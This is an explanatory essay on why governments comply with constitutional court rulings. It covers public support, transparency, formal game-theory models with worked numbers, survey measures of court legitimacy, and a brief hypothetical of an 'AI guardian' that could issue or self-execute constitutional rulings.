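# Public support and transparency as the source of courts' power to be obeyed, and what an AI guardian would change

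## Why courts that cannot force compliance are obeyed: the claim and its terms

Constitutional review is the power of judges to set aside a law or an official act because it conflicts with the constitution. Almost every Western-style democracy now has some version of it. American judges were reviewing state laws by the early nineteenth century. The practice came later to Europe, where Austria gave the power to a specialised constitutional court in 1920, and several countries did something similar when they wrote new constitutions after the Second World War and after 1989. Judges who hold this power must sometimes tell a government that it may not do something it wants to do.

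Courts have little power to enforce their rulings. Alexander Hamilton explained why in *Federalist 78* (1788), one of a series of essays in favour of ratifying the U.S. Constitution. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse, while courts have "neither Force nor Will but merely judgment" and depend on the executive even to carry out their judgments. Hamilton meant this as reassurance, since a branch with no soldiers and no money could do little harm to anyone's rights. But a government that loses a constitutional case still has the police, the treasury and usually a majority in parliament, while the court has only a written judgment. Yet governments seem to carry out most rulings against them.

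### Announcing a ruling and getting it carried out

The political scientist Georg Vanberg took up this puzzle in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005), first distinguishing the announcement of a ruling from its implementation. Some rulings require an official to stop doing something, while others require an act, as when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that President Nixon hand over the White House tapes. Most often a legislature or an agency has to rewrite a rule, so the court must rely on the people it has just overruled to carry out its decision.

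In August 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that Bavaria could not require a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. The Bavarian premier, Edmund Stoiber, vowed that the crosses would stay, and a campaign against the ruling collected more than 700,000 signatures by the end of the year. In December the Bavarian parliament passed a new ordinance that still put a cross in every classroom. If parents objected for serious reasons of belief, it required school principals to look for a compromise that took account of the majority's wishes. Stoiber had threatened defiance, which is open refusal to obey, but Bavaria's response was closer to evasion, which is quiet, partial or delayed non-compliance.

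Evasion can be much harder to see than that. In 1992 the same court struck down a fixed "base amount" that German parties received from public funds once they had won 2 percent of the vote. Parliament's replacement, passed in 1994, paid each party one deutsche mark per vote, plus an extra 0.30 for each of its first 5 million votes. Any party above 5 million votes therefore received a flat extra 1.5 million marks, and constitutional lawyers pointed out that this more or less restored the base amount. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single house of Congress could not veto the decisions of executive agencies. Over the next decade Congress passed more than 200 new statutes containing a legislative veto of some kind, according to a count by the scholar Louis Fisher that Vanberg cited.

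These cases are a reason to be careful about saying that courts are "usually" obeyed. Vanberg assumed that courts have often prevailed over stronger branches, but he also quoted a German newspaper's 1998 conclusion that legislative majorities routinely get around rulings that are politically damaging or expensive. We can't infer from striking cases how often courts are obeyed or defied, but these cases do show that obedience is not automatic, so it needs explaining when it happens.

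Courts may be obeyed because someone with the power to force compliance backs them. Russia's regional governments routinely ignored the Constitutional Court until President Putin pushed through a law, proposed in late 2001, that set deadlines for compliance. Its penalties applied to regional governments but not to federal institutions. Vanberg suspected that Putin cared less about the court than about controlling the regions. A court cannot use such backing against whoever provides it, and the hard case for constitutional review is when the strongest actor in the country has lost.

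### Loyalty that survives a disliked decision

An influential answer to the hard case is public support. It relies on a distinction that the political scientist David Easton drew in *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965) and revisited in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is satisfaction with what an institution is doing now. Diffuse support is lasting loyalty to the institution itself, which does not depend on liking its latest decisions.

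A football supporter can shout that the referee got the penalty wrong and still be appalled if the home club proposed to abolish referees and settle fouls itself. His specific support for the referee is very low that afternoon, but he still has diffuse support for refereeing.

Lasting support can still be lost. Around the time of Watergate, Easton wondered whether Americans were moving from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents, a difference he considered enormous.

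James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira, two American political scientists, applied the distinction to courts in research that began in the early 1990s. They reasoned that a constitutional court sometimes has to free a guilty defendant because the police broke the rules, or stop a religious majority from imposing its practices on everyone else. If people accepted only the rulings they liked, courts would fail in these cases. Courts therefore need diffuse support, which Gibson and Caldeira equated with institutional legitimacy. They measured it by asking people in surveys whether they would do away with the court or cut back its powers, rather than whether it was doing a good job.

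Gibson summarized the idea in the title of a later chapter, *Legitimacy Is for Losers*. People who win in court need no special reason to accept the result, so legitimacy matters when it leads the losers to accept a ruling they dislike, a response researchers call acquiescence. Gibson wrote of a "reservoir of goodwill" that protects the U.S. Supreme Court from the disappointments of both the public and political elites.

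Diffuse and specific support overlap but are distinct, though early researchers had trouble separating them. In a 1968 study of the Supreme Court, Walter Murphy and Joseph Tanenhaus defined diffuse support as the degree to which people think a court does its job impartially and competently. This resembles a judgment of performance, and Easton noted that a stricter classification would count it as specific support, which might explain why their measure tracked people's policy opinions so closely. Later measures separated the two better. Gibson reported that he, Caldeira and Vanessa Baird had found an average correlation of 0.33 between them for high courts around the world. At that level, one kind of support accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other, so much of people's loyalty to a court is not explained by whether they like its recent work.

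### The five links

Loyalty alone moves no official. To get from a survey answer to a government that carries out a ruling, the claim needs five steps:

1. The public is loyal to the court as an institution.
2. When a government defies or evades a ruling, the public learns of it.
3. Enough people then punish the officials responsible, by withdrawing votes, approval or cooperation. This is the public cost of disobedience.
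4. Officials foresee the cost, and comply with rulings they would rather ignore.
5. Judges foresee what officials will obey, and rule accordingly.

If the chain works well, voters rarely have to punish officials, who comply because they expect to be punished otherwise. This makes the claim hard to test, because a country in which voters never punish defiance could be one where the threat is highly effective or one where voters do not care. Compliance records are also hard to interpret, since a court that avoids every ruling the government might ignore will have a perfect record and very little influence. No single method gets around both problems, and different kinds of evidence bear on different links in the chain.

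The main evidence for loyalty comes from surveys and from experiments that present people with a ruling they dislike and ask whether they accept it. Both record what people say, and respondents give up nothing by saying they are loyal to a court.

The survey does not measure whether the public learns of disobedience. To study that, researchers can compare how governments respond to rulings that get a lot of publicity and rulings that get little, or to cases where non-compliance is easy to spot and cases where it is hard. Court records are the natural source for these comparisons.

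Experiments help most in studying punishment, since a researcher can invent an official who ignores a court and measure how much support he loses. Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson (2025), in *The Efficacy of Judicial Review*, ran experiments of this kind in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland. They concluded that courts the public sees as independent can lead citizens to punish executives who overstep the constitution, but weak courts cannot. The chain therefore requires people to believe first that the court is more than an arm of the government.

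Party loyalty may be another condition. In experiments in the United States, Driscoll and Nelson, in *The Costs of Court Curbing*, found some evidence that people punish politicians who attack courts, especially if they hold the court in high esteem, but that sharing a party with the politician could reduce the penalty. However, the podcast host Matt Grossmann, introducing an interview with Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson in *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?* (2025), summed up their findings on Americans by saying that partisanship did not seem to interfere. The two results may both hold, since voters may well react differently to a proposal to curb a court's powers than to a court's ruling against an executive.

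Officials' foresight is harder to measure because it depends on what politicians believe about voters, which opinion data cannot show. A minister who overestimates the public's anger will comply as readily as one who judges it correctly, while one who underestimates it may defy a court that the public would have defended. Formal models, including Vanberg's, predict when a government that expects a penalty will obey, and records of compliance show whether those predictions hold.

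The evidence for judges' foresight again consists of models and records of decisions, with an occasional report from inside a court. In 2012 the journalist Jan Crawford reported that Chief Justice John Roberts had changed his vote to uphold the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law, while the Supreme Court was drafting its decision. Gibson cited this as a report of a judge acting strategically to protect the Court's legitimacy. It is only one account of one vote, and it describes a slightly different motive from the one in the chain, since a judge can worry about the Court's standing without expecting anyone to disobey the ruling.

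This scheme fails at different points in the German and American cases of evasion. The revised party finance law and the surviving legislative vetoes lay in payment formulas and statutory provisions that few voters would read, so the public had little chance to learn of the evasion. In Bavaria everybody could see the crosses on the wall, but the threat of punishment was weak. A premier who resisted the ruling had hundreds of thousands of signatures on his side and probably stood to lose more by removing the crosses than by keeping them.

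### Transparency and legitimacy

Transparency in the second link means the chance that the public learns whether a government has complied. In writing about courts, the word more familiarly means openness about how judges reason, through published opinions, televised hearings and recorded votes. The two can vary independently. A court could publish every draft and internal memo, and citizens would still not know whether the finance ministry had paid what it owed. If a court ordered the release of a famous prisoner without giving reasons, the public would soon know whether he had been freed. Openness about reasoning may still affect how loyal people are to a court.

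"Legitimacy" causes more confusion because it has legal, sociological and moral senses, which Fallon (2005) distinguished in *Legitimacy and the Constitution*. Legal legitimacy depends on whether the law authorises something. Sociological legitimacy depends on what people believe, and Metzger (2020), in *Considering Legitimacy*, treated it as the public's acceptance of the Supreme Court's authority. The survey researchers mean something very close. Gibson borrowed the psychologist Tom Tyler's definition of legitimacy as a property that leads people to believe an authority is proper and just, and so to defer to it out of obligation rather than from fear or hope of reward. Sociological legitimacy is also called descriptive legitimacy. Normative legitimacy, Fallon's moral sense, depends on whether the authority is in fact justified.

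An observer can report that a population regards its court as legitimate without agreeing that it is. *Originalism and Legitimacy*, an essay on Fallon's later book, makes this point about legal systems in general. People may revere a court that serves a ruling party or despise one that is fair. Gibson said explicitly that he takes no view in his research on whether the Supreme Court ought to have a large store of legitimacy, and he allowed that some people may see benefits in a weak Court.

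All five links concern descriptive legitimacy. They would work the same way for a court that was badly wrong about the constitution, provided enough people were loyal to it. Normative questions are about whether the chain is a good thing and how the people in it should behave. Metzger, for example, asked whether judges may consider the Court's public standing when they decide cases, and argued that doing so strategically can be appropriate. Whether judges can foresee how their decisions will affect that standing is a separate, factual question.

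### AI guardians

An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system meant to uphold constitutional rules against the people in power. It would do some of what a constitutional court does: receive a complaint or notice a breach, decide whether an official act violates the rules, and issue a ruling. Such systems could take two basic forms, which differ in what happens after the ruling.

Suppose a parliament has voted money for a public broadcaster, a minister orders the treasury not to pay it, and the guardian finds the order unconstitutional. In the first form, the guardian publishes its ruling but depends on treasury officials to carry it out, and they may release the money, stall or refuse. In the second form, the guardian also controls the payment system, so the money goes out whatever the minister or treasury staff want. Such a ruling is self-executing, meaning it takes effect without any action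 by the officials it binds.

A single guardian might carry out some rulings itself and depend on people for others. It might be able to release a payment directly, for example, but need prison staff to free a detainee. Self-execution covers only the immediate effect of a ruling, here the release of this year's money. The minister in the example could still ask parliament to cut the broadcaster's budget the following year. Vanberg observed that governments often respond to ordinary courts' decisions even when those decisions formally require nothing of them. When a court strikes down part of an income tax, for instance, the legislature usually passes a new tax law.

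## Formal models of when governments obey courts

On the public-support account, officials and judges each act on a guess about how others will respond, and game theory studies such situations. A modeller specifies the players, their options, what they know and what they want, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Vanberg built such a model for courts and tested it on German data in *Legislative-Judicial Relations* (2001), then developed it further in his book.

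### Vanberg's game

The game has two players, a governing majority in the legislature and a constitutional court. The majority first decides whether to pass a law. If it does, the court upholds or annuls it. If the court annuls the law, the majority either complies or tries to evade the ruling. Voters make no moves, but the majority is worse off if it tries to evade the ruling and voters notice and support the court.

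When the legislative majority passes a law, it can't be sure whether the judges will object, and neither side can be sure whether voters will notice if the majority evades a ruling. Transparency in the model is the probability that voters will notice. The judges want their view of the constitution to prevail, but being ignored also harms them, because a visible failure weakens the court's authority in later cases.

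Game theorists solve such a game from the last move backwards. If voters are unlikely to notice evasion, or do not care about the court, the majority will evade any ruling it strongly dislikes. Judges who foresee this let many laws stand, and the majority legislates much as it would if there were no court. If voters support the court and are likely to notice evasion, the majority will comply, so the judges can annul whatever they think unconstitutional. The majority can foresee this and may drop or weaken a constitutionally doubtful law before anyone brings a case, which political scientists call autolimitation. Between these two cases, the judges cannot tell whether the majority will comply, so they annul some laws and the majority evades some of those rulings.

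The outcome can shift from deference towards judicial control when public support is stronger, transparency is greater, or the majority has less at stake in the law.

### A simplified version with numbers

The version below is much simpler than Vanberg's, and its numbers are invented. Let *b* be what the majority gains by keeping its policy in spite of the ruling. Let *c* be the public cost if voters catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. Complying is worth zero. Evading brings *b* for certain and costs *c* with probability *p*, so its average value is *b* − *pc*. The majority therefore evades when

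*b* > *p* × *c*.

If the majority gains *b* = 4 by evading a ruling and loses *c* = 10 with probability *p*, its choice depends on *p*. At *p* = 0.3, the expected loss is 3, which is less than the gain, so the majority evades. At *p* = 0.5, the expected loss is 5, so it complies. The threshold is *p* = 0.4, where the expected loss equals the gain.

Suppose the court gains 2 if it strikes down a law and the majority obeys, loses 3 if the majority evades the ruling, and gets zero if it upholds the law. If *q* is the chance of compliance, the expected payoff from striking the law down is 2*q* − 3(1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 3, which is positive only when *q* is above 0.6. So a court that is only slightly more likely than not to be obeyed should still uphold the law, because it loses more from evasion than it gains from compliance.

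The remaining step is the majority's first decision, whether to pass the law. Suppose passing it takes time and effort worth 1, the law brings a benefit of 4 if it stands, and the majority would obey a ruling against it. Then the law is worth passing only if the chance of annulment is below three quarters. Above that, the majority doesn't pass it, so no case arises for anyone to count.

Because *p* and *c* are multiplied, public loyalty makes no difference if *p* is zero, since voters cannot punish what they never learn about. If *p* is 0.02, the public penalty *c* would have to exceed 200 to deter a majority that stands to gain 4. The German party finance law was probably a case like this.

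A majority can often choose how visible its disobedience will be. Suppose open refusal would keep the whole benefit of 4, but voters would notice nine times out of ten. With *c* = 10, open refusal is worth 4 − 9 = −5. A quiet redraft might keep only 3 of the 4 but be discovered just one time in ten, which makes it worth 3 − 1 = 2. The majority prefers the redraft to both open refusal and compliance. Loyalty to a court may therefore change how a majority disobeys more than how much it disobeys, and a country with no open defiance may still have a good deal of evasion.

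Courts can push back by raising *p*. They can hold public hearings, which attract reporters, and write precise rulings, which make it easier to check what the government did afterwards. But a precise ruling doesn't guarantee compliance. Vanberg cited Mary Volcansek's finding that, in rulings on media pluralism in the 1980s and 1990s, Italy's constitutional court twice listed what an acceptable law would need to contain, and parliament twice passed a law that did not conform. Such a list helps lawyers spot the evasion, but voters may not hear about it, and the list gives those who do hear no reason to care.

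Transparency helps a court only when the public is on its side. If *c* is below zero, meaning that voters would reward the government for ignoring the ruling, each increase in *p* makes defiance more attractive. Bavaria's premier faced roughly this situation over the crucifixes. An article summarised on the political science site PoliSciData models this case formally for unpopular courts. It argues that public awareness creates electoral pressure to ignore such courts, and finds support for this in rulings of European Union courts.

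### Cautious courts and good records

In the simplified game, if the judges knew *b*, *c* and *p* exactly, they would strike down laws only where the majority was going to comply, so observed compliance would be 100 percent however weak the court was. Evasion occurs in the model only when judges misjudge the majority or don't mind losing.

The effect is easiest to see when the judges are again unsure of *b*. Suppose *c* is still 10 and the judges think all values of *b* between 0 and 10 are equally likely. The majority complies when *b* is less than 10*p*, so the chance of compliance is *p*. Suppose also that the laws the judges object to are spread evenly across all levels of transparency. Only the harm an evaded ruling does to the court varies below.

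| Court's loss from an evaded ruling | Strikes down laws when *p* is above | Share of objectionable laws struck down | Rulings obeyed | Objectionable laws actually stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| 18 | 0.9 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

The public is equally loyal in every row. Yet the court with the best compliance record stops the fewest laws.

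Counting annulments instead doesn't solve the problem. A court may annul few laws because it is too weak to act, or because it is so strong that majorities have stopped passing laws it might annul.

Judges can also compromise, which the simplified game leaves out. Schroeder (2017) modelled a court that can issue a weaker ruling than it would like, to stay within what the other branches will tolerate. How much the court has to concede depends on how much the other branches would lose by defying it. If obeying a sweeping judgment means giving up 4 and obeying a narrow one means giving up 2, then at *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 10 the majority evades the sweeping judgment and obeys the narrow one. A researcher who codes the narrow ruling as "law struck down, government complied" will count it as a success and miss the court's concession.

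Courts usually make this kind of concession before publication, when nobody outside can see it. The crucifix ruling is a rare case where the concession came afterwards. As protests grew, the German court issued a hasty press release saying the first sentence of its decision had been "misformulated". The new reading seemed to bar only crosses the state required. This did little to calm the protesters, and by then one of the judges in the majority was worried enough to publish a newspaper editorial on why court rulings deserve respect. In the model's terms, the judges had probably misjudged *c*.

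Because *p* and *c* only appear multiplied together, we cannot separate the effects of support and transparency using compliance figures alone. We can still test the model's prediction that transparency should improve compliance a lot where public support for the court is strong and hardly at all where it is weak. Raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 2 to the expected penalty for evasion when *c* is 10, but only 0.2 when *c* is 1. Vanberg looked for effects of transparency in the German court's decisions and also interviewed judges and legislators.

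### Why citizens would punish anyone

The model assumes that the public will punish a government for ignoring a court. This is a strong assumption, because a voter who turns against the government gives up other things she may want from it, such as lower taxes, and her one vote will almost certainly not decide the election. There is some evidence that politicians do expect punishment. The law review article *Majoritarian Judicial Review* cites a growing number of studies which find that popular support for courts gives vote-seeking politicians an electoral reason not to curb them. However, these studies concern attacks on courts, such as bills to reduce their powers. Such bills are public from the start, so the studies tell us little about evasion that few people see. Evidence that punishment happens also doesn't explain why any voter would take part in it.

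*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can survive opposition from one group but not from everybody. Suppose there are two groups, and the ruler attempts a violation that would make each of them lose 3. A group that resists loses 1 by doing so. If both resist, the ruler backs down and each loses only 1. If one resists alone, the violation goes ahead and that group loses 4. In this example, a group is better off resisting if it expects the other to join in with a probability above one third. It is an equilibrium for both groups to resist, and also for neither to resist.

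The case is harder when the ruler harms one group and leaves the other alone, or shares the proceeds with it. The unharmed group gains nothing today by resisting, so it will join in only if it expects to be the next victim or to get help in return later. Weingast thought citizens would struggle to resolve such asymmetries without some central device. He used the framework to explain pacts among elites and England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced one king and set limits on the next.

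His account is about a ruler and citizens, but it extends naturally to courts. When judges announce that the government has broken the constitution, every group hears of the violation and knows that the others have heard of it too. This can work even if nobody much likes the court, just as drivers can follow a traffic light without liking it.

If this is why citizens punish, transparency requires more than it does in Vanberg's game. Voters have to know about the evasion and also know that other voters know. Punishment should also change abruptly, when expectations shift from one equilibrium to another, and it should be weak after an ambiguous ruling or one from a badly divided court. A survey could show very high loyalty in a country where nobody would act on it, because each person expects the others not to act.

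In *Court of Public Opinion*, Stephenson (2004) gives voters a different reason to punish a government that defies a court. They want good policy but know less about a law than the government does, so they use the court as a second opinion. When the court's opposition is better evidence about a law than the government's support, rational voters hold the government to the court's veto. In the earlier version, Stephenson (2003) offered the model to justify the common assumption that disregarding a court hurts a government, and to show the limits of that assumption.

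In an invented example, a government considers 100 good proposals and 100 bad ones. It passes 90 of the good ones and, because some bad laws help its friends, 50 of the bad ones. The court objects to a fifth of the good laws and four fifths of the bad ones, or 18 good laws and 40 bad. A voter who knows only that the government passed a law and the court objected to it should conclude that the law is probably bad, with odds of about two to one. If the court instead objected to half of all laws regardless of quality, it would object to 45 good laws and 25 bad ones, and the voter should side with the government.

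Stephenson's account and the loyalty account make different predictions about popular laws. On the loyalty account, diffuse support matters most when people like the law that the court has struck down. But on Stephenson's, the court's objection should carry least weight with voters who are already sure the law is good, because they don't need a second opinion. Bavarian parents, for example, already knew whether they wanted crosses in classrooms.

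The two accounts also differ on judges appointed by the government. Suppose such judges object to 10 of the 50 bad laws and only 1 of the 90 good ones. Their rare objections are excellent evidence that a law is bad, so if people punish the government on the strength of that evidence, the objections should hurt it badly. If punishment depends instead on loyalty to an independent institution, they should hurt it much less, because people would feel little loyalty to a court full of the government's friends. Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson find that only courts with a reputation for independence can trigger punishment. This fits the loyalty account somewhat better, but it isn't decisive, because people may assume that a dependent court has nothing useful to tell them.

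Information from courts can also make politicians behave worse. Elected leaders sometimes pander by adopting policies that voters think are right, despite having private reason to believe otherwise. *Judicial Review and Political Posturing* (Stephenson and Fox 2011) examines how such leaders act when they know a court may intervene. Judicial review can discourage pandering by alerting voters to an unjustified policy, but it can also encourage it, because leaders get credit for acting boldly while the court prevents the consequences.

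This second possibility complicates any count of obedient governments, because a leader who never wanted the policy to take effect will denounce the judges and then comply, even with no threat from voters. In the simplified game, *b* is zero or negative for this leader. James Rogers described a more innocent version in *Information and Judicial Review* (2001), where legislators may welcome a court's veto because judges see how a law has turned out in practice. Researchers could distinguish such cases from fear of voters by looking at what the majority does after complying. A majority that complied only under threat should try to bring the policy back by some less visible route, while one that was glad to be rid of it should let it drop.

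In Weingast's and Stephenson's models, the court already has some standing with the public. Clifford Carrubba's *A Model of the Endogenous Development of Judicial Institutions in Federal and International Systems* (2009) examines where that standing comes from. In his model, governments have agreed on common rules, such as free trade, that benefit them all as long as most comply. Each is tempted to break the rules when compliance becomes burdensome, and a court can help by distinguishing reasonable excuses from cheating. At first the court has no public support, and governments follow it only when they would rather obey than see the arrangement collapse. If the arrangement works, citizens may come to value the court's part in it and begin to punish their own government for ignoring it. Governments may then obey rulings they would have ignored in the court's early years.

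In Carrubba's account, obedience comes first and public support follows. This seriously complicates research that compares countries. If governments obey courts that have high public support, the support may have produced the obedience, but the same correlation would appear if much of the causation ran the other way, as in Carrubba's account. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to follow the same courts over time. If Carrubba is right, a new court that challenges its government over something important should usually lose, even in a country whose citizens say they approve of courts, and support should rise after a run of successful rulings.

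### Obedience without an angry public

Some explanations of why governments obey courts do not depend on voters punishing governments. Vanberg listed several earlier ones in *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency*, the theory chapter of his book. One, now known as the insurance theory, is that parties may value an independent court when they take turns in government and opposition. A party that expects to lose office some day wants judges who can protect it when it does, so it tolerates them while it governs.

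Suppose the party in office gains an extra 4 a year by governing without a court, and a party in opposition loses 6 a year without a court's protection. A party that expects to hold office half the time would lose by destroying the court, because on average it would gain 2 a year and lose 3. A party that expects to govern four years out of five would gain 3.2 and lose 1.2, so it has little reason to obey. Stephenson also modelled this bargain in *When the Devil Turns* (2003) and concluded that it holds only if elections are competitive, judges are fairly moderate, and the parties care about the future and dislike risk.

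The insurance and public-support theories both predict that governments will usually obey courts in competitive democracies, so the useful evidence comes from places where the conditions behind one theory change and those behind the other don't. If a party becomes dominant while the court stays popular and the press stays free, the insurance theory predicts less obedience and the public-support theory predicts no change. However, a dominant party may also worry less about losing votes, which weakens the public's hold on it. Obscure cases offer a cleaner comparison. Opposition lawyers read statutes that voters never will, so insurance should produce compliance even when the public knows nothing, provided the government's and opposition's interests conflict. Insurance gives no protection when those interests align, as they did under the German party finance law, which paid government and opposition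 parties alike and left neither side much reason to guard the court's ruling against the other.

Obedience may also depend on the administrators who carry out a government's policies. Dragu and Polborn, in the *Journal of Politics*, modelled a ruler who prefers an illegal policy but relies on administrators to implement it. If they put little effort into it, the ruler may do better with a legal policy he likes less. For example, an illegal policy worth 10 to him yields 5 at half effort, while a legal one worth 7 yields 6.3 at 90 percent effort. The administrators face a coordination problem much like that of Weingast's citizens, since each one's effort depends on how much he expects from his colleagues. Two governments with identical laws can therefore differ in how much their rulers lose by breaking them.

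This model predicts that, with publicity held constant, illegal policies that need thousands of cooperative officials should fail more often than those a few loyalists can carry out. Under the public-support account, in which voters restrain the government, the number of officials needed should make no difference.

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that many officials obey because they think they ought to. In *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age*, the legal scholar Richard Fallon (2018) argued that the rule of law rests on a network of ethical commitments among officials, judges and the public. Without them, he wrote, no institutional structure can guarantee that anyone will follow the law. He thought American courts have authority only within "politically constructed bounds", and usually prevail because they usually stay inside them. He did not conclude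 that officials must obey every ruling.

Fallon used two hypothetical cases to show where the bounds lie. In one, the Supreme Court orders the president to stop excluding Muslims who have not gone through a screening process that other travellers are spared. In the other, it orders the president to invade Iran. The president defies the Court both times and claims that each branch may interpret the constitution for itself, a view known as departmentalism. Fallon hoped that Congress would impeach and remove the president in the first case and back him in the second. If citizens think as he does, the value of *c* varies from ruling to ruling, because the same loyal public would punish defiance if the judges seemed to be doing their job and applaud it if they did not.

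In the simplified game, an official's sense of duty adds a separate term to the cost of evasion, so the majority evades only if *b* > *pc* + *n*, where *n* is how much breaking the law bothers those in charge. Unlike the public cost, *n* does not shrink when *p* falls. If governments obey obscure rulings that nobody is likely to check about as faithfully as famous ones, even when obeying means giving up a lot and no rival or administrator is pressing them, duty is a better explanation than fear of voters. The behavior of a leader who cannot run again is weaker evidence, because he may still care about his party's prospects. Politicians' statements about their motives are weaker still, since they can easily claim to act from duty whatever their motives.

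A small number of politicians showed such scruples in the party finance episode. Fifteen Social Democratic members of the German parliament publicly objected that the 1994 law was unconstitutional and refused to vote for it. The federal president, Richard von Weizsäcker, shared their concern and delayed signing it for a considerable time, which no German president had done before. None of them seems to have had anything to fear from voters by going along quietly. But the law passed without the fifteen members' votes, and von Weizsäcker eventually signed it.

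## Surveys of public support for courts

In the formal models, a government that ignores a court suffers more when more of the public is loyal to the court. Loyalty is harder to measure than popularity, because someone who tells a pollster that they like the Supreme Court may mean that they value having such a court, or only that they liked a recent ruling on guns.

### Asking people whether to get rid of the court

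In *The Etiology of Public Support for the Supreme Court* (1992), Gregory Caldeira and James Gibson proposed a way to separate loyalty to a court from satisfaction with its judges. They reasoned that people who are loyal to a court should oppose fundamental changes to it even when its judges annoy them, so they used a 1987 national survey to ask Americans about such changes. On this measure, the general public's loyalty was only weakly related to political ideology and much more strongly related to commitment to democratic values.

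Researchers have revised the questions several times since. In *Has Legal Realism Damaged the Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court?*, Gibson and Caldeira (2011) used six statements in a national survey from 2005 and 2006. The table lists the statements in paraphrase, with the share of respondents whose answer favoured the Court. The remaining respondents include both critics and people with no opinion.

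| Statement | Answers favouring the Court |
|---|---|
| If the Court made many decisions that most people disagreed with, it might be better to abolish it | 75.6% |
| The Court can usually be trusted to decide rightly for the country | 70.7% |
| The Court has become too independent and needs reining in | 59.2% |
| Justices who keep going against the majority should lose their posts | 54.9% |
| The Court should have less right to decide some controversial issues | 49.7% |
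| The Court gets too mixed up in politics | 35.9% |

The Court looks secure or embattled depending on which row one reads. The statements about trust and politics also differ from the other four because respondents have to judge how the justices behave. Someone could think the Court is far too political and still strongly oppose abolishing it. Gibson and Caldeira combined all six answers into one score, so their measure of loyalty probably includes some specific support. The answers were reasonably consistent with one another, with a reliability score of 0.67 out of 1. A shorter set from 2023 keeps the statements about abolition and removal, drops those about trust and politics, and adds one about making the Court less independent. Its reliability is higher, at 0.77.

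Pollsters more often ask about job performance. Gallup's *Supreme Court* (2007), which tracks poll results over time, gives the standard question, which is whether people approve of the way the Court is handling its job. This measures specific support directly. Questions about confidence in the Court sound closer to loyalty, and for years researchers used them to measure it. *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court* (Gibson, Caldeira and Spence, 2003) compared confidence with several measures of legitimacy in a 2001 national survey. It concluded that confidence reflects both short-term and long-term judgments, but depends more on satisfaction with the Court's current performance. A fall in confidence may therefore mean only that people dislike what the Court has done lately.

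Gibson, Caldeira and Baird (1998), in *On the Legitimacy of National High Courts*, extended the research to eighteen countries, including the United States, much of Western Europe and several former communist states. They found an average correlation of 0.33 between diffuse and specific support. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had as much support as the U.S. Supreme Court.

The study also found that people tend to credit a court for decisions they like more than they blame it for decisions they dislike. Satisfaction with a court and loyalty to it were more closely correlated where the court was older. The study suggests that an older court has had time to please one group after another. If each major decision pleases a random half of the public, then after five decisions only about 3 percent of people have never been on the winning side, and most have had some reason to become loyal.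 But if the same half wins every time, the other half never gets that reason to become loyal, however old the court is.

This fits Carrubba's account, in which courts earn public support gradually, but it is weak evidence for that account. Gibson and colleagues had essentially one survey from each country, so they used the court's age in place of change over time. Old courts are mostly in old democracies, which differ from new ones in many other ways. Courts that lost public support early may also have lost their powers, and so never lasted long enough to be counted among the old courts.

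### Positivity theory

Gibson and Caldeira use positivity theory to explain why people might credit courts more readily than they blame them. In their account, someone who follows a case because she cares who wins also sees the robes, the courtroom and the deference lawyers show to the judge, and she comes to see courts as a different kind of institution from legislatures. If her side loses, this impression partly offsets her disappointment. Gibson and other colleagues later tested the effect of judicial symbols in an experiment, but the main survey evidence for the theory is that people who know more about courts are more loyal to them.

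In the 2005–06 survey, Gibson and Caldeira asked how justices get their jobs, how long they serve and which institution has the last say on the Constitution. About 43 percent of people answered all three questions correctly. The correlation between knowledge and loyalty was 0.36, higher than the 0.20 Gibson had found between Americans' party identification and their views on abortion. Gibson, Caldeira and Baird found that knowledge and loyalty were also correlated in other countries, regardless of how satisfied people were with a court's recent output.

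Knowledge doesn't raise support for every institution. Gibson and Caldeira cited work by John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, who found that Americans who were more aware of Congress supported it less. So well-informed people's greater support for courts can't simply reflect a habit of approving of government.

However, people who already admire the Court may be more inclined to read about it, as Gibson and Caldeira acknowledged. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Most Americans Support Checks on Presidential Power* (2025) reports a similar association between jury duty and belief in the courts' legitimacy. Jurors do not choose to be summoned, so this could be better evidence that exposure itself matters. But only about 55 of the 1,363 people surveyed (4 percent) said they had served on a jury, and those who serve may differ from those who get excused.

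The contested presidential election of 2000 was a harder test of the theory. That December, the Supreme Court stopped the Florida recount in *Bush v. Gore*, which effectively made George W. Bush president. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence compared a survey from the height of the controversy with surveys from 1987 and 1995 and found no fall in the Court's legitimacy. Positivity theory can explain this because the case drew enormous attention to the Court, and attention exposes people to its symbols.

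Public attention does not always increase support for a court. When the Senate was considering Samuel Alito's nomination in 2005 and 2006, interest groups ran television advertisements for and against him. Gibson and Caldeira found that the politicised advertisements reduced loyalty to the Court, and suspected that viewers had learned from them to see it as just another political institution. This finding makes positivity theory more believable but also harder to refute, because a researcher can credit the Court's symbols if loyalty rises after a controversy and blame the politics if it falls. The theory can be tested only if researchers specify beforehand what kind of exposure people are getting.

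### Knowing that judges have discretion

Positivity theory also raises a puzzle about openness. People who follow courts closely ought to notice that judges often disagree and have some discretion. If people were loyal to courts because they believed judges mechanically apply the law, the best-informed people should be the least loyal. Judges sometimes seem to worry about this, and describe their work as if they had no discretion.

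Most Americans do not believe that judges apply the law mechanically. In Gibson and Caldeira's survey, 65 percent agreed that justices have a great deal of leeway, and 57 percent agreed that justices often base decisions on their personal beliefs while claiming to follow the law. Only 1.9 percent gave the mechanical answer to all four questions on the subject. Yet a bare majority, 50.4 percent, rejected the statement that justices are little more than "politicians in robes". The belief that judges have discretion was only weakly correlated (0.12) with the belief that they are politicians.

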